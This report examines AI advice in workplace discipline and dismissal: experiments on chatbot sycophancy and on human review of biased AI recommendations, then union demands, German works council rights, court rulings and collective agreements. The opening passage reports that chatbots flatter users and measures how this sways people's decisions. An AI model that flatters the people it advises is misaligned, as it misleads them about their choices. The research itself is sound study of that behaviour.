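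The likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser provides useful information and people partly discount the flattery. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than no chat at all. Judged by their first replies, the standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

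Everyone in the experiment started from the same description of the problem. In Case C, a manager uploads an employee's file and asks whether to warn or dismiss the employee, so the manager chooses which facts to give the chatbot. If the file is one-sided, the chatbot can give balanced arguments about it and still reach a one-sided conclusion.

The experiment also found that people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. That confidence is harmless when the advice is good, but in a dismissal it could make a manager less willing to listen at the hearing.

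However, people can trust an adviser more without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Managers may likewise praise a chatbot's advice without following it, so asking them how much they trust the tool is a poor way to measure its influence.

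### How well managers do without AI

The alternative to AI advice is a manager's unaided judgment, which has well-documented faults. For example, managers avoid giving low ratings. UNSW Business School cites studies in which 60% to 70% of employees typically received one of the top two ratings, whatever their performance. Lenient ratings can later harm an employee, who may hear for years that their work is fine and learn otherwise only when a new manager arrives, without having had a chance to improve.

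Managers also favor people like themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality. In an American study that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Rilke and Sliwka compare human and AI ratings most directly. On the typing task, human raters gave workers almost 10 points more out of 100 when they knew the rating would determine a bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' when there was no bonus and almost 13 points smaller when there was one. Human raters also gave very different ratings to workers with the same result.

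This is a strong argument for using AI to rate work that an employer can count, such as completed orders. It applies much less to misconduct or a disputed complaint. The human raters were online workers judging strangers, and the number they saw was an unbiased sample of the worker's performance. Real workplace data can be biased, as when cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers for other people's driving. A model that closely follows such data will be wrong more consistently than a manager who knows the route.

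### Does a duty to review make things worse?

If people are poor at catching bad advice, a legal duty to review it may do more harm than good. Ben Green made this argument about government agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argued that human oversight doesn't reliably protect people from an algorithm's mistakes, and that requiring it gives agencies a "false sense of security." They adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected, and can avoid accountability for the harm because a human was supposed to be in charge.

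How well Green's objection applies to employers depends on what human review does under each law. Under California's privacy regulations, a manager's involvement replaces the employee's notice and appeal, so if the review doesn't work, the employee loses both and gets nothing in return. The objection is weaker against the EU AI Act, which requires oversight in addition to the provider's other duties.

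Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. An employee can ask a manager to explain a dismissal and take account of a sick child or a broken promise. That has value even if the manager is no more accurate than the software. But the manager has to meet the employee and be able to change the result, so signing a list of 100 names isn't enough.

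A second reply is that the experiments tested a weak kind of review. Gaudeul and colleagues gave people only the facts the AI had used, and Wilson and colleagues gave their participants four minutes. Nobody could phone a reference, look at the original records or question the applicant. Reviewers with independent evidence might do much better.

This is plausible but still mostly an assumption. It also doesn't justify laws that accept the weaker kind of review, such as SB 947, which lets a person corroborate a recommendation with the data behind it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If the same rule applied to dismissals, an employer would have to test whether its managers can spot planted errors before relying on them to catch real ones.

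### Review designs that have been tested

The evidence from HR professionals best supports correcting the advice before anyone sees it. The Joint Research Centre's fair system removed the gender gap in participants' choices, whereas warning them about the biased system did not prevent discrimination. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, though, and leaving out gender and nationality made it somewhat less accurate.

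Some evidence also supports making people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. The task was very different from deciding whether to dismiss a colleague. Still, a manager who writes down a view first also creates a record that would be useful under Colorado's draft rules and in a British tribunal, so an employer has little to lose by requiring it.

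Letting managers adjust how the algorithm works makes them more willing to accept a low rating of an employee. In the experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys, managers who could change the weight of different kinds of customer feedback used the low rating 63% of the time, about as often as others used the high one. Letting them change only the final score made no difference. The researchers attribute the effect to managers feeling that they understood the calculation. But the experiment did not test whether the rating was right, and managers who can change the weights can also use them to rank an employee they dislike last.

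Human and AI raters distinguish better between people when they rate several together against a clear standard. When GPT-5-mini rated five job applications at once, its average error fell by roughly a quarter. Rilke and Sliwka cite earlier research that found a similar improvement in human raters. For dismissals, the standard matters more than the comparison, because someone will rank last even when everyone meets the standard.

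The evidence for bias training is weak. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures. These participants selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes as much as 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

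Reviewers need real authority to override the AI, but that authority alone does not ensure that they correct bad advice. Participants in both hiring experiments were completely free to ignore the AI, yet its bias still affected their choices. Interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues may help explain why. The professionals they interviewed generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

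The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends that organizations write such guidance, let reviewers give reasons for overriding the AI, and monitor the final decisions for bias instead of testing only the software. Nobody has yet shown in an experiment that this combination of measures works. An employer could start by comparing the people its software flagged with the people it dismissed, by group and by manager, and looking into any manager who almost never disagreed with the software.

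## What unions demand and what they have won

Unions want rights that cover everyone a tool affects and that apply before anyone uses it. A dismissed employee usually sees only their own dismissal letter, while the employer can compare the people its software flagged with the people it dismissed. So far unions have made their clearest gains against fully automated decisions and intrusive monitoring, and have won much less on advice that a manager reads and accepts.

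### What unions want done about AI advice

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) addresses advice most directly. Its resolution (ETUC, 2022) would allow algorithmic systems "at most" as assistance. A person would have to make each decision, using transparent criteria agreed with the union or other workers' representatives. ETUC adds that "a mere reference to the result of a software is not sufficient." In Case C, where a manager follows a chatbot's recommendation to dismiss an employee, the manager would need reasons that fit those criteria.

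Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) commissioned a draft law, which Parliament has not adopted. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, written by the lawyers Allen and Masters (2024), would cover any employment decision "taken or supported by" AI that could have legal or similarly significant effects. It would treat discipline, termination and performance assessment as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. Its examples include a bank's AI performance rankings and a warehouse system whose safety alerts trigger a review of a worker's conduct.

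The bill would clearly cover Case C and Case D, in which software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of staff and a manager confirms each dismissal. It might also cover Case A, because a chatbot's general answer about lateness arguably "supports" the dismissal that follows. But the explanatory notes suggest that government guidance might address routine decisions with "significant direct human intervention and control," so an exemption for human review could return through the guidance.

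In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, demands human review of "automated decisions" and a right to appeal "AI-driven decisions" about discipline and firing, but it defines neither term. An employer could argue that a dismissal wasn't AI-driven because a manager considered the AI's recommendation before deciding. UNI Global Union, which represents service-sector unions worldwide, also called for a right of appeal to a human in its 2017 principles, but it didn't specify how much the AI must have influenced a decision for that right to apply.

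| Demand | AFL-CIO | TUC's draft bill | ETUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Human review and a right of appeal | Reconsideration on request | Human decides by agreed criteria |
| Notice | Workers know what data employers collect and how they use it | Register of systems; personal explanation on request | Plain-language information as early as possible |
| Access to data | Consent and opt-in for workers | Members' data for the union, normally anonymized | Full access for representatives |
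| Before use | Negotiation over adoption | Consultation at least a month ahead | Impact assessment with representatives |
| Banned uses | Systems that exclude people on protected grounds | Harmful use of emotion recognition | Fully automated decisions; predictions about union membership or politics |
| Veto | None stated | None | Over algorithmic monitoring |

Unions disagree about consent. The AFL-CIO wants workers to opt in to data collection, whereas ETUC considers individual consent an insufficient basis for these systems because the employer has more power than the worker. ETUC has the better argument when tools are used in dismissals, because one worker's refusal doesn't protect their colleagues.

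ETUC also comes closest to demanding a veto. Under its 2022 resolution, an employer could use algorithmic monitoring only if it proved a justified interest and reached a collective agreement. The TUC's bill requires the employer to consult "with a view to reaching agreement," but doesn't stop it from going ahead if talks fail. The TUC now goes beyond consultation in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, which asks the government to extend statutory bargaining to new technology.

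ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) calls for workers and their representatives to have a right to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions. ETUC probably means that someone must reconsider a decision and reverse it if it was wrong. But read literally, the demand would let employees cancel their own dismissal, so an employer could fairly ask who makes the final decision.

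industriAll Europe reports that ETUC has repeated its call for a directive covering these demands, most recently asking for it to be included in the planned Quality Jobs Act. ETUC's *Letter to MEPs* (2025) asked members of the European Parliament to support such a directive. Two months later, the Parliament backed the idea by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025).

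In California, unions won SB 947, the state's law on AI in discipline and dismissal, but lost the independent investigation they had wanted. They also won a ban on workplace AI surveillance that infers or predicts workers' emotions, one of several bills listed by the California Federation of Labor Unions. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a bill they wanted, which would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

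### What collective rights can reach

Most individual rights arise from a decision about one person, who must know or suspect that AI was involved to use them. A union can ask about the tool itself. In Case D, union representatives could learn about the 5% cut-off before the first dismissal and object to it. A later review of one employee's file would leave the cut-off in place.

Unions can also look for patterns across their members. Under the TUC's bill, a union could request up to 52 weeks of the data about its members that the employer uses for AI decision-making, and the employer would have two months to provide it. The union might then notice if the software flagged part-time staff twice as often as full-time staff, while each dismissed employee would know only their own score. The same right could help with performance reviews, which individual rights often don't cover.

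The TUC's bill would link these collective rights to dismissal. Allen and Masters propose making a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk AI decision-making. The employer would have to prove that its use of AI was fair, and the tribunal would have to consider whether the employer had assessed the risks and consulted staff. New employees could bring this claim without completing the usual qualifying period.

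The bill fits purchased software better than a manager's occasional question to a chatbot, because an employer can't consult the union a month before each time a manager opens ChatGPT. The employer would have to consult about chatbot use in general, then either approve it for certain purposes or forbid it. If a manager ignored the rules, the union would still have nothing to inspect.

Unions also need people who can interpret the information employers give them. Tea Jarc, an ETUC official, told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with algorithmic management. ETUC therefore wants employers to pay for outside experts. The EU AI Act will require employers to tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system, but this notice is of limited use to representatives who don't know what to ask next.

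### How a German works council can block a tool

Germany already gives workers' representatives something close to a veto over many of these tools. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which is legally separate from the union. The council's powers come from the Works Constitution Act.

The employer must first tell the council about planned AI use, in good time, and discuss the effects on staff. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides still have to agree on who it is and the cost.

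The council must consent to any technical system meant to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Germany's Federal Labor Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends and whether or not the system uses AI. The court has even applied it to software that analyzes performance data typed in by people. The scoring software in Case D would almost certainly need consent, and so would an official chatbot that managers use to evaluate personnel files.

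If the employer introduces such a system without consent, the council can ask a court to stop it. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement between them. The council can delay a system and bargain over its terms, but can't keep it out forever by refusing consent.

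Two other powers matter for Case D. An employer needs the council's agreement on general criteria for assessing staff and on guidelines for selecting people for dismissal, even if AI draws up the guidelines. An employer that wanted a policy of dismissing the lowest-scoring 5% would need the council's agreement, or a decision by the board, on both the policy and the software.

Before each dismissal, the employer must also give the council its reasons and hear the council's views. A dismissal without this hearing is void. The council can't veto an ordinary employee's dismissal, but the employer has to disclose the facts on which it actually based its decision. If an AI score was one of them, leaving it out would be risky. In Case C, the council could therefore ask what the manager had uploaded while the employee still has the job.

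An agreement with the council can forbid the employer to use monitoring data for discipline, but in June 2023 the Federal Labor Court ruled that such an agreement can't by itself prevent a court from considering the data. The case concerned video footage of a worker accused of leaving before a shift he was paid for. An agreement can still deter employers from looking at the data, but an employee can't count on it to keep evidence of serious misconduct out of a trial.

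### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

On January 16, 2024, the Hamburg Labor Court considered whether these rights cover an ordinary chatbot. A company had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT for work and published guidelines for its use. Employees used it through a browser with their private accounts. The group works council asked for an urgent order to stop this until the company had negotiated.

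The court refused because it classified the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer can issue alone, and not as rules on conduct in the workplace, which require consent. It also rejected the argument about monitoring, because although ChatGPT's maker might record what employees typed, their employer had no access to those records. A separate agreement with the council already covered monitoring through the browser.

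The ruling was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings and depended heavily on the private accounts, so it doesn't give employers general permission to use chatbots without the council. An employer could monitor managers through a company subscription that lets administrators see who asked what.

The ruling is an even weaker precedent for Case C. In Hamburg, employees used ChatGPT to do their own work, whereas in Case C a manager uses it to evaluate somebody else. The employer does receive that evaluation, because the manager acts on its behalf. If HR told managers to use chatbots this way, the council would have a strong argument that its consent was necessary. The council's position would be weaker if one manager used a chatbot secretly, since the employer could say that it had never introduced the tool.

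### Information rights in Spain and Italy

Spain gives workers' representatives a right to information about a tool but no power to block it. Since 2021, its Workers' Statute has required companies to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. The word "affect" covers advice as well as automated decisions. In Case D, the council could ask what the software measures and what cut-off it uses, even if a manager carefully reviews each dismissal.

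In 2022 Italy adopted a similarly broad duty, requiring employers to inform workers and union representatives about automated systems that provided relevant indications for managing or ending employment. The government limited the duty to *fully* automated systems in 2023. An employer can now argue that the rule does not cover a tool because a manager makes the decision, although the rule still refers to systems that provide "indications," as advisory tools do.

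### What union contracts say

The Teamsters' contract with UPS contains one of the clearest limits on using monitoring data to discipline workers. Under the 2018–2023 national agreement, UPS couldn't dismiss an employee solely on the basis of information from GPS or a "successor system," except for dishonesty with intent to defraud the company. For other dismissible offenses, it had to confirm the violation by "direct observation or other corroborating evidence."

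That is stricter than SB 947, which lets an employer check a software output against the data that produced it. A UPS manager would have needed something besides the GPS record, such as a supervisor who saw the driver parked at home. The exception for dishonesty is a weakness, because employers often treat a mismatch between a tracker and a timesheet as fraud. It is also unclear whether an arbitrator would count a chatbot that summarizes a driver's file as a "successor" to GPS.

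Spain's 2021 agreement for the banking sector, between the banks' association and unions including CCOO and UGT, mentions AI explicitly but covers less. Employees have a right, with legal exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables. Banks must inform workers' representatives when HR decisions rest exclusively on digital models without human intervention. Neither provision helps an employee if a manager considered the model's recommendation before deciding. An amendment to the Workers' Statute a few weeks later gave the representatives broader information rights than the agreement had.

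Unions' descriptions of their contracts can be hard to assess. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) tells its negotiators to seek protection against unfair automated decisions, including on discipline. NABET-CWA's *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Represents CWA at AFL-CIO AI Symposium* credits the union with "groundbreaking" protections against AI used in surveillance and discipline, but doesn't quote a clause. The wording matters because a promise to notify the union about new software would give a dismissed member much less protection than a rule on evidence.

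Unions are more active in Europe, though much of their work concerns delivery and ride-hailing apps. The European Trade Union Confederation's manual *Negotiating the Algorithm* documents a growing number of collective agreements on algorithmic management, according to WageIndicator's *Guide on algorithmic management* (2025). Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* (2025) says the manual focuses particularly on platform work. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that weak federal oversight is pushing unions to negotiate their own safeguards. Their main concerns are job losses and the use of members' names and likenesses, which leaves less room to bargain over rules on dismissal.

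A union contract can protect workers even if it never mentions AI. Most US union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause," and an independent arbitrator can reinstate a fired worker if the employer doesn't prove it. Federal labor law also generally requires employers to give the union information relevant to a grievance. In Case C, the union could request the manager's prompts and the chatbot's answer if it suspected they existed. In most states, nonunion employees have neither protection.

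### Trading away SB 947

A California union can agree that SB 947 won't apply to the workers it represents. The collective agreement must:

- waive the law explicitly, in clear and unambiguous terms
- set the workers' wages, working conditions and other terms
- provide "protection from algorithmic management"

The law doesn't define that protection or require it to match what the workers give up. One union could obtain an independent investigation before any dismissal based on a score, while a weaker one might accept a promise to "use AI responsibly" and a small raise. An employee or the Labor Commissioner could argue that the promise protects nobody and so the waiver is invalid, but the law's wording gives them few criteria for judging the promise.

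A waiver removes all of SB 947's duties, including the ban on relying solely on software, though discrimination law and the state's privacy regulations would still apply. A union should therefore get the ban written into the contract before agreeing to a waiver.

The best reason for a union to waive SB 947 in exchange for contract terms is enforcement. Employees can't sue directly under the law, and its civil penalty is low, whereas an arbitrator enforcing a contract could give someone their job back. In return for the waiver, a union might ask for advance notice of new tools, access to scores and a rule like the one at UPS. But the low penalty also limits the union's leverage, because an employer that can comply cheaply has little reason to concede much for an exemption. Many unions may do better to keep the law's protections and bargain for more.

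### What employers say, and how unions reply

The first objection is cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed cities, counties, school administrators and hospitals among the opponents of SB 947, along with Uber and the technology industry's associations, so opposition extended well beyond software vendors. The TUC's bill would probably cost employers more than SB 947, because a company with 20 covered tools would have to assess each one and consult about it every year. The bill would let ministers relax some duties for employers with fewer than ten staff, but that does little for a firm of 30.

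Unions reply that consultation prevents expensive mistakes. The TUC cites a Microsoft report as evidence that giving workers a say in AI design increases productivity. This evidence is persuasive for tools people use in their own jobs but weaker for a tool that ranks them for dismissal, because the workers consulted may prefer a less accurate tool that threatens fewer jobs.

Confidentiality is a more difficult issue, because vendors want to protect their methods and employees may not want a union to see their ratings. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a union challenging promotions wanted the company's aptitude tests and employees' scores. The US Supreme Court ruled that the company didn't have to give the test papers directly to the union, and that it could require employees' consent before disclosing their scores. An employer could use the ruling to resist a demand for its scoring software.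 But Detroit Edison had offered to show the material to a psychologist chosen by the union, and an independent expert could examine an AI tool in the same way.

The TUC's bill deals with colleagues' privacy by making anonymized data the default. Anonymizing works for a warehouse of 800 people but not for a team of six, where everyone will recognize the person who took three months' sick leave. ETUC's demand for full access "at all times" needs stronger safeguards, such as the duty of secrecy that German law places on works councils and their experts.

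Employers also defend their freedom to manage. They argue that they should decide what good work is and which tools to use because they answer for a team's results. Unions can point to Germany, where employers have long needed the works council's agreement on general rating criteria but can still dismiss individual employees over its objections. In its resolution, ETUC also seeks legal protection for managers who reject the software's recommendation, a kind of managerial freedom that employers may overlook.

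The employers' best argument may be consistency, since a single tool with a clear standard can reduce favoritism. ETUC replies that software doesn't account for context, citing a call-center system that gives an employee a low score for mood with no record of a death in the family. Both points can be true of the same tool. Consistent scores could also help a union, because arbitrators often overturn a dismissal if the employer treated someone else more leniently for the same conduct. If the software gave two drivers the same score and the company dismissed only one, the union would want that record.

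European employers have already accepted part of the unions' case. In 2020 BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, signed an agreement with ETUC that called for human control over machines and AI at work. But it has opposed a new directive, arguing that the GDPR and the AI Act already provide enough rules. That argument is reasonable for fully automated dismissals, which the GDPR restricts, but less convincing for AI advice, because neither law gives workers' representatives a right to negotiate over the tool before a manager starts using it.
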